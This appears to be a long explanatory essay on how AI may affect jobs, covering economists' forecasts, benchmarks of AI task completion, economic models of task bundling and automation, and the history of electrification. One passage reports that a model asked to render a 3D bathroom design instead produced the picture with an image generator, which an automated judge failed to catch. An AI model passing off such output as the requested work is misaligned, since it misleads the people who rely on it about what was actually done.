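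Forecasters' own answers suggest that better forecasts of AI capability would not change their job forecasts much. If every economist became certain that rapid progress was coming, the median forecast of labor force participation in 2050 would fall from 58.3 to about 55 percent. Among economists who imagine rapid progress, the middle half of forecasts range from 50 to 60 percent. For forecasters to be greatly underestimating job losses, they would have to be wrong about how capable AI affects employment, and the fact that they underestimated AI's progress in mathematics is weak evidence of that.

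Forecasts of adoption are better evidence, and these were also too low. Todd reports that most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4 percent of work by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7 percent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. This suggests that the diffusion lag may be shorter than forecasters think. But people can spend a lot on AI that helps them work without anyone losing a job, and 5.7 percent of work is still a small share.

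Most forecasters, including Todd, also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right. If AI's abilities arrive earlier than forecast but its effects on jobs don't, the gap between the two will be longer than those forecasters expected. Being right so far is only weak evidence that they forecast well, though, because nearly everyone who expects large job losses expected them after 2026. In the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), more than 1,500 employers expect 89 million more jobs by 2032, but they were forecasting their own markets and did not assume rapid AI progress.

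Nobody can score the forecasts for the rapid scenario yet. If experts judge at the end of 2030 that it has happened, the economists' forecasts of 59.3 percent labor force participation and AI use in 24.2 percent of work hours can be compared with the actual figures. If participation is near 59 percent but AI use is far higher than forecast, that would mean firms had adopted AI quickly and people had found other work. If both are near the forecasts, jobs would have survived because firms were slow to change.

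## How much of a whole job can AI do today?

The economists' forecasts for rapid progress assume AI that can outperform every bookkeeper by the end of 2030. Current models come closer to that on single tasks than on whole projects. In 2025, the best models gave usable answers to about 70 percent of single written tasks. In mid-2026, a newer model completed only 15.8 percent of whole freelance projects to a standard a client would accept.

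### Single written tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, ran the broadest test of single tasks. From the O\*NET task list, they kept the tasks on which a language model could cut the time a person needs by at least a tenth. This left 6,648 tasks, for which they had about 12,000 realistic examples, most of which would take a person between one and ten hours. Five of 41 models attempted each example. People with experience of the work then gave more than 60,000 ratings, from 1 to 9, of how a manager would see the results. A 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without edits, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better than that.

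Across all the models, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7 and 27 percent scored 9. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

If this progress continues, Mertens and colleagues expect a success rate of 88 to 97 percent by 2030, depending on the length of the task. They found that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At one halving every two and a half years, a failure rate of 30 percent in 2025 would fall to about 8 percent by the middle of 2030. They treat the projected success rates as an upper bound, because growth in computing power could slow. These rates are also for answers that are only just good enough. For answers better than an average worker's, they project 78 to 91 percent.

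### Tasks that take a person days

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are models that can use tools and work through many steps, and fits a curve relating their success rate to the time people needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50 percent success rate. The agents usually finish several times faster than people.

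In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that it doubles every 3.6 months.

The trend is more certain than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran an earlier version of the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.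 Some of the early growth in horizons was therefore easier to achieve.

The 27-hour figure is for tasks whose answers METR can check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

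### Finished work for a client

GDPval, a test that OpenAI released in September 2025, covers finished work such as reports, spreadsheets and slides from 44 occupations. Experts in each field compare the AI's version with a professional's, without knowing which is which. The best model at the time matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. Three months later, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-5.2, did so in 70.9 percent.

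The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole jobs that clients had already paid freelancers to do, including 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects worth more than $140,000 in total, or about $600 each. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

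The best agent managed this on 2.5 percent of projects when the index came out in October 2025. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, or 38 of the 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The testers gave the agents generous conditions, with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the best agents today would probably score higher.

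Those 38 successes may not have been cheap. The testers capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project. At that limit, the total would have been $36,000, or about $950 per success, compared with the roughly $600 that clients paid on average. The actual cost was lower because most projects finished within their budgets, but a client would also have to pay someone to identify the 38 acceptable projects.

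### Tasks that colleagues hand over

Tests inside companies come closer to ordinary employment because somebody needs the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

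These percentages cover only the tasks researchers chose to hand over. They probably keep the work they expect an agent to get wrong, so the success rate across all their work could be much lower. This bias could also hide progress, since researchers who come to trust the agents will give them harder tasks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared the length of tasks that AI agents can complete inside OpenAI and Google with the length he extrapolated from benchmark scores. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated length was 33 times the one inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. By his figures, agents at OpenAI are that reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes. He discusses several objections, including that some of the tasks may be impossible for anyone.

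The gap is smaller at a 50 percent chance of success. Since 46 percent is almost half, OpenAI's internal horizon in October was probably not far below two to four hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Part of this difference arises because METR times contractors who have never seen the project, and it acknowledges that they probably take longer than someone who does such work every day.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met its standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities.

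### Why project scores are so much lower

| Work given to the AI | Human time | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One written task (Mertens and colleagues) | About 1.5 hours | Above 70 percent, 2025 |
| One self-contained software task (METR) | Up to 27 hours | 50 percent, late 2026 |
| A research task from a colleague (OpenAI) | 2 to 4 hours | 46 percent, October 2026 |
| A whole freelance project (Center for AI Safety) | 11.5 hours (median) | 15.8 percent, mid-2026 |

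The tests used different models and standards, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But the results differ too much for that to be the whole explanation, and the length of the work doesn't explain the differences either.

**Errors compound.** Suppose a piece of work takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins the result. An AI that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes the work correctly only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99 percent per step, it succeeds 82 percent of the time. To succeed 99 percent of the time, it could make only about one mistake in every 2,000 steps.

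Under the same assumption that errors arrive at a steady rate, an agent is reliable only on tasks much shorter than its 50 percent horizon. The task length it completes 99 percent of the time is about 1/69 of the length it completes half of the time, because ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.99 is about 69. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours would have a 99 percent horizon of about 23 minutes.

Calculations that compound errors are too pessimistic for many kinds of work, because agents can notice and correct their mistakes. In the ratings that Mertens and colleagues collected, a task ten times as long had a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower. If errors simply compounded, a 60 percent success rate would fall to 0.6 percent (0.6¹⁰) over the same increase in length. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on longer projects than on shorter ones. Compounding fits software better,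 since METR's software tasks get much harder for AI as they get longer.

Outside software, many projects probably fail because they need something AI can't yet do. The Center for AI Safety gives transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game as examples of work that professionals can do quickly but current agents can't do. Economists use the term O-ring production for work in which one bad part spoils the whole. In an animated advertisement, for example, good drawings don't make up for bad timing.

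**Instructions on the job are incomplete.** A tester has to write down what counts as success, which removes some of the work. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, written for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test. They expect systems with higher scores to be more useful, but argue that even very high scores wouldn't show that AI can automate a digital profession, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. In September 2026, in an earlier report also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. People at the company still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours also needed at least one human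 intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

**Tests leave out context that workers have.** METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire or a freelance contractor. A bookkeeping test might provide a ledger, a bank statement and a request to match them. The plumbing firm's bookkeeper also knows that one supplier trades under two names and that the owner sometimes pays for parts with his own card. She could write all this down for the AI, but she may not know which facts matter until a figure looks wrong.

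**AI is a poor judge of its own work.** The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models, but it then overestimated the success of two newer models by factors of 2.9 and 2.3. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and produce a realistic picture of the design. It made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering its 3D model, which was crude. Catching this requires opening the 3D model in the right program and looking at it, the kind of computer use that agents find hardest. They are improving, though. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

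A company that can't rely on AI to find the failures has to pay a person to look for them, even when most of the work is good.

### What the last few percent cost

AI that never needs human help may cost more than it is worth, even if someone could build it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models how much of a task a firm should automate. Adding data, computing power or model size makes AI more accurate, but each addition helps less than the last, so the cost of further gains rises steeply near perfection. Each gain in accuracy also saves less human work than the last, because less remains. The firm should stop when the next improvement would cost more than the labour it would replace.

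Take the bookkeeper's largest task, entering receipts and bills, and suppose that her time on it costs $20,000 a year. Let e be the share of entries that the AI gets wrong. Suppose also that the AI costs $200/e a year, that wrong entries are easy to spot, and that she redoes only those. (These figures and the formula are invented, and simpler than the model in the paper.)

| Entries the AI gets wrong | Cost of the AI | Cost of her time | Total |
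|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 10 percent | $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| 5 percent | $4,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| 2 percent | $10,000 | $400 | $10,400 |
| 1 percent | $20,000 | $200 | $20,200 |

The cheapest choice is an AI that gets a tenth of the entries wrong. Cutting errors to 1 percent would cost more than using no AI. In general, if an AI with error rate e costs c/e and having people do all the work costs W, the total cost is lowest when e = √(c/W).

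If 100 firms with the same needs split the cost equally, c falls from $200 to $2 for each firm, and the best error rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. Each firm then pays $400 in total, and the bookkeeper spends about seven minutes a week on entries instead of twelve hours.

Li and colleagues applied their model to computer vision, using 420 tasks in 263 occupations and a survey of 3,778 experts. When each firm builds its own system, about 11 percent of the pay for these tasks is worth automating, mostly through partial automation. The share rises sharply when one service supplies the whole economy.

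They conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, rather than just a stage on the way to full automation. This is convincing for specialised systems that one firm pays for, but less so for general models shared by millions of customers. In their results for those models, AI does the large majority of each task that firms choose to automate. Some human work may always remain, but a firm doesn't need to employ a bookkeeper to do seven minutes of it a week. Their economic model also gives little indication of how long these results will hold, since c falls whenever a better general AI model arrives.

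### Physical work and robots

None of these tests includes physical work. Mertens and colleagues left out purely physical tasks, METR's tasks are mostly software, and the Remote Labor Index covers only work that people can do remotely. Among the occupational groups that Mertens and colleagues tested, AI did best in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69 percent, and worst in law, at 49.8 percent. The repair figure means that AI can often handle the written part of a repairer's job, such as an estimate or a fault report, rather than the repairs themselves. The tests also leave out most work that depends on other people, such as getting a plumber to remember what he did with a receipt.

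Robots are most useful where people have arranged the surroundings to suit them. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and more than 4.6 million in use. Most repeat the same movements in factories, where the parts arrive in the same place every time. Roads are less predictable, but by the end of 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities.

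Homes and building sites vary much more. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not been trained in, though its researchers acknowledged that the robots still made frequent mistakes. Robots have probably improved since then, but tidying a bedroom is much easier than replacing a pipe behind a wall, where a plumber may not know what is there until the wall is open.

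Progress in robotics is harder to speed up than progress in software. Companies could train language models on the enormous amount of text on the internet, but they have to collect much of the data on how to grip and move objects themselves, by operating robots or simulating them. A failed attempt can also break something. And although 100 firms can share the cost of developing a robot's software, each still has to buy its own robots. As in the bookkeeping example, sharing lowers the cost of the AI almost to nothing, but a plumbing firm that wanted to replace ten plumbers working at ten addresses would need about ten robots.

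## Why can a job survive when most of its tasks are automated?

The simplest forecast treats a job as a list of tasks. If software takes over 32 of the 40 hours a plumbing firm's bookkeeper works each week, the firm needs her for only 8, and one person can keep the books of five such firms. Bookkeepers will then have less work unless five times as many firms want one.

In May 2026, Amodei suggested that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people will spend their time on the other 10 percent and produce far more. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, agrees in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that this can happen, but lawyers who hand 90 percent of their work to AI might also find that there is less legal work to do and that firms need fewer of them.

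Whether a job survives when most of its tasks are automated depends partly on how those tasks fit together. Three theories from 2026 give different reasons why a person might stay: the worker does her remaining tasks better, someone has to check the machine's work, or splitting the job costs more than it saves.

### One bad task spoils the rest

In 1986, a faulty rubber seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, regardless of how well engineers had built the other parts. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the seal in 1993. In this theory, a product's value depends on multiplying the quality of all its tasks, so one task done very badly makes the whole product nearly worthless.

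Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this idea to a worker with a fixed number of hours. The firm can rent a machine of a given quality for any of her tasks. She then divides her hours among her remaining tasks and does them better because she has more time for each. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

The economist Alex Imas explains the model step by step in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* The quality of a task is the worker's productivity, a, times the hours she spends on it. If she has h hours for n tasks, and machines of quality θ take over k of the tasks, then

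output = θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

In a job with five tasks and ah equal to 5, the quality of each task is five times the share of time the worker spends on it. Without machines, she spends a fifth of her time on each task, does each at quality 1, and produces an output of 1. The machines do each task at quality 0.8, so they are worse than she is at every task.

| Tasks the machines do | Quality of each task she keeps | Output |
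|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 2.96 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.05 |
| 5 | none left | 0.33 |

Output is highest when the machines do three of the five tasks. Their lower quality alone would cut output to about 0.51 of its original level (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), but she does her last two tasks 2.5 times as well as before, so output rises to 3.2 times the original (0.51 × 2.5 × 2.5). Giving up a fourth task would let her do the fifth twice as well, but output would fall because a machine of quality 0.8 would replace her work of quality 2.5.

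On a checklist of tasks, this job would appear three-fifths automated just when the worker contributes the most. Exposure scores also add up tasks separately, so Gans and Goldfarb conclude that these scores overstate job losses when output depends on the qualities of the tasks multiplied together. But higher output per worker doesn't guarantee jobs, because employment also depends on how much more customers buy.

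The worker's pay depends on how much the firm would lose without her. The next table shows the most that she and the machines can produce together as the machines improve.

| Quality of the machines | Tasks she keeps | Output with her | Output of machines alone | Share of output lost without her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 3.2 | 0.33 | 90% |
| 1 | 2 | 6.25 | 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 1 | 80 | 32 | 60% |
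| 4 | 1 | 1,280 | 1,024 | 20% |
| 5 | 1 or 0 | 3,125 | 3,125 | 0% |

The outputs become unrealistically large because five improved qualities multiply, and in a real market the price would fall as output grew. The difference between the two output columns matters more because it is the most the firm would pay her. It rises from 2.9 to 256 as the machines improve, then falls to zero as they catch up with what she can do on her last task when she gives it all her time.

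*O-Ring Automation* finds that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because machines raise the value of the tasks that people keep. Gans warns that wages become harder to predict once full automation is a credible option. One reader who commented on Imas's essay concluded that white-collar workers would become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value.

The cost of machines can also make adoption sudden. Suppose that renting a machine for one task costs 1.6 times what the worker produces alone. One machine of quality 1 would raise output from 1 to 2.44 but leave only 0.84 after rent, less than the worker produces alone. Three such machines would raise output to 6.25 and leave 1.45. If machines improve gradually, this firm rents none until their quality reaches about 0.95, and then rents two at once.

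Imas adds that firms have the strongest reason to automate jobs with few tasks. If a firm spends $10 million to automate a task and connect the machine to the rest of the business, it saves the whole wage when that task is the entire job, but still has to pay someone when the job has 19 other tasks. He therefore worries more about the roughly 3 million American truck drivers, whose job is mostly to get from one place to another safely, than about management consultants, who have higher exposure scores.

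The focus mechanism works only if more time makes the work better. In the example, quality rises in proportion to time, without limit. If it rose only with the square root of time, the best choice would be to automate two tasks, and output would rise by 38 percent instead of 220 percent. If extra time made no difference to quality, the firm could gain only by cutting the worker's hours or giving her more customers. A plumbing firm would probably gain little if someone spent 40 hours a week instead of 8 tracing its receipts and completing its tax forms. A lawyer could more easily use the extra time to improve a client's case.

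The comparison also assumes that customers can't make up for low quality with quantity. Ten sets of machines with no worker would together produce 3.3, slightly more than one worker with three machines. This doesn't help someone who needs one good legal defence, but it might be fine for a shop that needs thousands of product descriptions.

### Checking only the last step

The order of the tasks doesn't matter in the O-ring model, but it does in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, where Mert Demirer and four colleagues describe production as a sequence of steps that all have to succeed. A worker can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. If AI does several steps in a row, which Demirer and colleagues call an AI chain, she checks only the last one. They count the earlier steps as automated because nobody checks them.

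If one check takes t minutes and AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the worker has to repeat the chain until it succeeds, which takes her on average

t / (q₁ × q₂ × …) minutes

The paper's example has three unnamed steps. The table uses bookkeeping tasks for the steps and minutes for the units of time.

| Step | By hand | One check of AI's work | AI's success rate | Average time with AI, step by step |
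|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the month's payments into the ledger | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Decide which account each odd payment belongs to | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Draw up the summary | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the bookkeeper considers each step separately, she should do the first two by hand and let AI draw up the summary, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI instead does all three steps and she checks only the summary, each attempt takes her 4 minutes. All three steps succeed in about 26 percent of attempts, so she needs 3.9 attempts on average, or 15.6 minutes.

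A bookkeeper can keep her job because someone has to check the final result of a chain of automated tasks, yet still lose some of the tasks she is better at. For example, AI might decide which account unusual payments belong to, even though it gets this wrong 70 percent of the time and she does it much better.

Two assumptions make the chain look better than it might be in a real office. The first is that checking the summary reveals any mistake in the earlier steps and takes no longer than it would if she had done those steps herself. Her check could take up to about nine minutes before the full chain took longer than the 35.4-minute arrangement. The second is that each attempt is independent of the last. An AI that doesn't know that the firm's owner sometimes pays for parts with his own card will probably make the same mistake every time, in which case retrying won't help.

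The order of a job's steps can decide whether a firm uses AI at all. Demirer and colleagues describe a job with two steps that AI does badly and two that it does fairly well. If the steps alternate, the fastest option is to do all four by hand, which takes 28 minutes. If the two steps that suit AI are next to each other, AI can do both and the worker can check them together, which cuts the total to about 24 minutes. Both versions of the job would have the same exposure score.

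The theory also implies long periods between reorganisations. In another of the paper's examples, a job has one step that is hard for AI and one that is easy, and AI becomes more reliable at both as a single measure of its quality rises towards 1. Below 0.5, the firm doesn't use AI. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does only the easy step, and the time needed falls from 14 minutes to about 10. Above 0.92, the firm chains both steps, and the time falls to 4 minutes as quality approaches 1, so most of the saving comes from the last small improvement in quality.

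The evidence comes from conversations with Claude that Anthropic matched to work tasks. These conversations show which tasks people use AI for, but not the order workers do them in. Demirer and colleagues therefore had a language model put each occupation's O\*NET tasks in order. They also used a catalogue of 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement, in which practitioners had recorded the order themselves.

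In both sets of data, the steps that AI does are next to each other more often than they would be by chance. The average run of these steps is 1.45 steps long in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. After allowing for the kind of occupation or work, a task is 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the one just before or after it does, a sizeable difference given that people use AI for only 13 percent of the tasks in the sample. Among business processes with the same share of exposed steps, people use AI less where those steps are scattered. Demirer and colleagues found no clear effect of scattering in the occupations, perhaps because the language model's estimates of the order were too rough.

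The paper presents these findings as associations, not proof of cause. They also don't test the theory directly, because a step counts as done by AI whether or not a person checked it. They show that people use AI for neighbouring steps, but not that anyone skips the check between them. The average run is 1.45 steps, so more than half of the runs are a single step.

### What makes a job costly to split

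Firms rarely give every task to the cheapest person who could do it, because whoever takes over has to find out what the last person did. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour because she can handle taxes, and a clerk who can only enter receipts would earn $18. Giving the clerk her 12 weekly hours of receipt entry would save $144 a week. But each hour they spend explaining things to each other costs $48, so three hours of explaining a week would use up the saving. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* gives the example of university professors, who wipe their own boards for the same reason.

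*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. AI can either help a worker who does both tasks or do its task alone while a person does the other. If the tasks are cheap to separate, the bundle is weak. AI takes over one task, the job narrows, and employment falls unless customers buy much more at the lower price. If the tasks are expensive to separate, the bundle is strong. AI then makes the worker better at her job, but she still does both tasks and keeps her share of what customers pay.

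In *The task is not the job*, Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, describes three conditions that strengthen the bundle of tasks that makes up a job. The most familiar is that nobody knows in advance which tasks a customer will need. A routine call about a bug may turn out to involve a much harder account problem when the customer is already talking to the AI. His co-author Yanhui Wu spent time at a Chinese customer service firm that had used its own specialised AI model for two years. A senior manager there told Wu that separating routine from delicate work would require constant switching between AI and people, which would cost too much.

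According to Garicano, a job can also survive when doing one task makes a person better at the next. A radiologist who has talked to the patient and read the clinical record will read the scan better than one who sees only the image. Garicano's remaining condition is that people often can't tell who caused a bad result. If AI drafts a document and a person signs it, banks, regulators and clients still want a person to hold responsible, and the law may require one.

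Unpredictable work alone doesn't protect a job. In *May Your Job Be Messy*, the journalist Peter Coy reports Garicano's point that receptionists never know what the next visitor will want, yet a kiosk can replace them because most requests are easy to handle.

Travel agents show both sides of the theory. Garicano writes that US employment of travel agents is more than 60 percent below its dot-com peak because online booking was easy to separate from the rest of the job. The agents who remain mostly plan expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. Part of that rise may have happened because the lowest-paid agents left.

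The theory is much easier to apply in hindsight. If we call a bundle strong because the job survived and weak because it didn't, the theory explains nothing. A proper test would measure, before AI arrives, how hard the tasks are to separate, for example by counting the hours that workers spend on hand-offs. Garicano himself acknowledged in a July 2026 talk that there is little good research on which bundles will survive, according to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026).

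### Radiologists since 2016

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, said that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs* reports that the number of radiologists in the United States has since risen by 17 percent, and their average pay has gone from about $350,000 to $570,000. Hospitals also have a near-record share of radiologist posts they can't fill, even though the US Food and Drug Administration has approved more than 870 radiology AI tools, by Imas's count.

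Garicano argues that Hinton mistook one task for the whole job. As Coy summarises the argument, a radiologist also talks to patients, advises surgeons, trains younger doctors and signs the diagnosis. The focus mechanism would also explain the high pay, because a radiologist who no longer has to sort routine scans can spend longer on the difficult ones, where her judgement is worth more.

The figures fit both theories, but they would also fit if bundling hardly mattered. Pay rose by about 63 percent while the number of radiologists rose by only 17 percent, which suggests demand for them grew faster than supply. Some of the pay rise is inflation, and some may come from limited training places or from doctors ordering more scans. The existence of 870 tools doesn't show that software can replace a radiologist's reading, since a tool may look for only one condition. If AI still can't read the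 full range of scans, radiologists would have kept their jobs even if the bundle were weak.

A better test would compare hospitals where AI reads most routine scans with hospitals where it doesn't. If bundling protects radiologists, those in the first group should spend more time with surgeons and patients, and their hospitals should not be hiring fewer radiologists. National totals can't settle this, but they do show that a forecast based on a single task was badly wrong about the job for at least ten years.

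### Two kinds of clerk

Office software automated routine work for both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but accounting clerks became fewer and better paid, while inventory clerks became more numerous and worse paid. Autor and Thompson (2026) use this contrast in *Beyond Job Displacement* to show that the number of automated tasks is a poor guide to what happens to workers.

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks the software took over. It removed the simpler parts of an accounting clerk's job, such as routine bookkeeping, and left the exceptions and problem-solving. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so those who could earned more. Inventory clerks lost the part of their work that required expertise, and many more people could do the rest.

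Automation could also raise or lower the skill required of the plumbing firm's bookkeeper. If software enters the receipts and she keeps the tax forms, the firm needs someone at least as skilled as she is. If software completes the tax forms and she keeps chasing plumbers for receipts, the firm could hire almost anybody who is polite and persistent. A human job survives in both cases, but she would want to keep only the first.

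None of the three theories explains this contrast on its own. Under the focus mechanism, the remaining tasks should become more valuable in both occupations, but inventory clerks' pay fell. The mechanism assumes that the same worker stays and spends more time on the remaining tasks, and it leaves out the people who can now compete with her for the job. The weak-bundle theory explains why both jobs narrowed, but whether pay rises or falls depends on how scarce the remaining skills are.

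Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models scarcity by assuming that a job's wage depends on the task that requires the most expertise. If the price of expertise stays the same, a worker's pay rises or falls with the expertise required by the hardest task she still does.

Workers within one occupation can fare differently. Freund (2025) combined data on job content with estimates of workers' skills to project the effects of language models. In highly exposed office jobs, the model projects that people who specialise in processing information leave and lose pay, while those who are good at coordination or dealing with customers stay and earn more. These projections suggest that some workers can suffer large losses even if the number of jobs in their occupation stays stable.

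### Firms can redraw the job

Firms choose which tasks to combine in one job, and AI can change the costs that affect this choice. The bookkeeper kept the 12 hours of entries because handing them over would have taken three hours of explaining each week. If AI kept a clear record of every payment and query, the explaining would take only 20 minutes and cost $16. The firm would then save $128 a week by splitting the job, even though no machine had become better at any bookkeeping task.

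Gans likewise concludes in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that AI can change the boundaries of jobs without automating anything, only by reducing the loss of context between workers. In the talk that Markus' Academy summarises, Garicano calls this the real danger for workers. If coordination becomes easy enough, little of each job remains, many more people can do what is left, and pay collapses.

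Some evidence suggests that clients are already combining tasks in new ways. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, examined job postings on Upwork, a website where businesses hire freelancers. They compared postings that involve AI, such as those asking for AI skills or for someone to improve AI's output, with other postings. The AI-related postings asked for only slightly more tasks, but they more often paired tasks that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI. Their fixed-price budgets were about 52 percent higher than those of other postings in the same month and category of work.

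Chin and colleagues work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if people believe that AI creates richer work for freelancers. Their data also come from freelance postings, where jobs are easiest to redefine because clients write a new posting for each project. An employer who wants to split a bookkeeper's job has to change the role of someone already doing it. New kinds of AI work would also naturally involve unusual combinations of tasks, so the postings aren't evidence that older jobs are being split up.

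The theories also give reasons to expect that a bundle of tasks that has stayed together for years will break up quickly. In the O-ring example, the worker becomes more and more valuable to the firm until machines nearly match her on the last task. In a chain of tasks, a small improvement in AI can suddenly make it worthwhile to reorganise several steps. *Workflows and Automation* adds that workers learn from doing related tasks, so they may keep doing some that a machine could do because the practice makes them better at the rest. Automating the first few tasks in such a group therefore changes output very little, while automating the rest changes it much more.

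If this is right, an occupation could have a long interval between parity and feasibility, then a short one between feasibility and adoption. By the time a machine can do the bookkeeper's last task, the firm already uses machines for the others, and its records are probably machine-readable. You could therefore infer almost nothing about the second interval from steady employment during the first.

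Gans shows that a strong bundle can also preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. An accountant who signs off the accounts might keep her job while the firm stops hiring the trainees who prepared them. Coy reports Garicano's concern that trainees have always done dull work in exchange for their training, and that this exchange ends once AI does the work for almost nothing. The occupation would then look healthy until the senior accountants retired and too few trained people were left to replace them.

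Sudden changes at individual firms don't have to add up to a sudden change in the occupation, though. Firms differ in how well they can use AI, so they reach their thresholds at different times. When Demirer and colleagues extend their model to the whole economy, people and AI replace one another gradually as the set of firms that find AI worthwhile changes. The whole occupation would change at once only if most firms reached the threshold together, for example because they all rent the same AI model and a new version is good enough for all of them.

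Even a firm that has passed its threshold can't reorganise immediately. It has to move its records, retrain some people, dismiss others and decide who will do the remaining tasks, and it may have to do this while still sending out plumbers every morning.

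## Why did electricity and computers take decades to change production?

Moving records and retraining staff are examples of complementary investment, the economists' term for the redesign, training, data and equipment that a technology needs before it becomes profitable. When usable electric motors arrived in the 1880s, American factories needed far more of this investment than a plumbing firm does today. Their productivity began to grow rapidly only after 1919.

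Electricity and computers are the standard examples of general-purpose technologies, which spread across most of the economy and prompt further inventions. People who expect AI to change work slowly often begin their argument with the history of these two technologies.

### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In most American factories of the early 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned iron or steel "line shafts" that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were working, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces how electricity replaced this system over about fifty years.

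At first, factory owners only replaced the engine with a motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The mill could now use power from a dam some distance away, but nothing changed on the factory floor.

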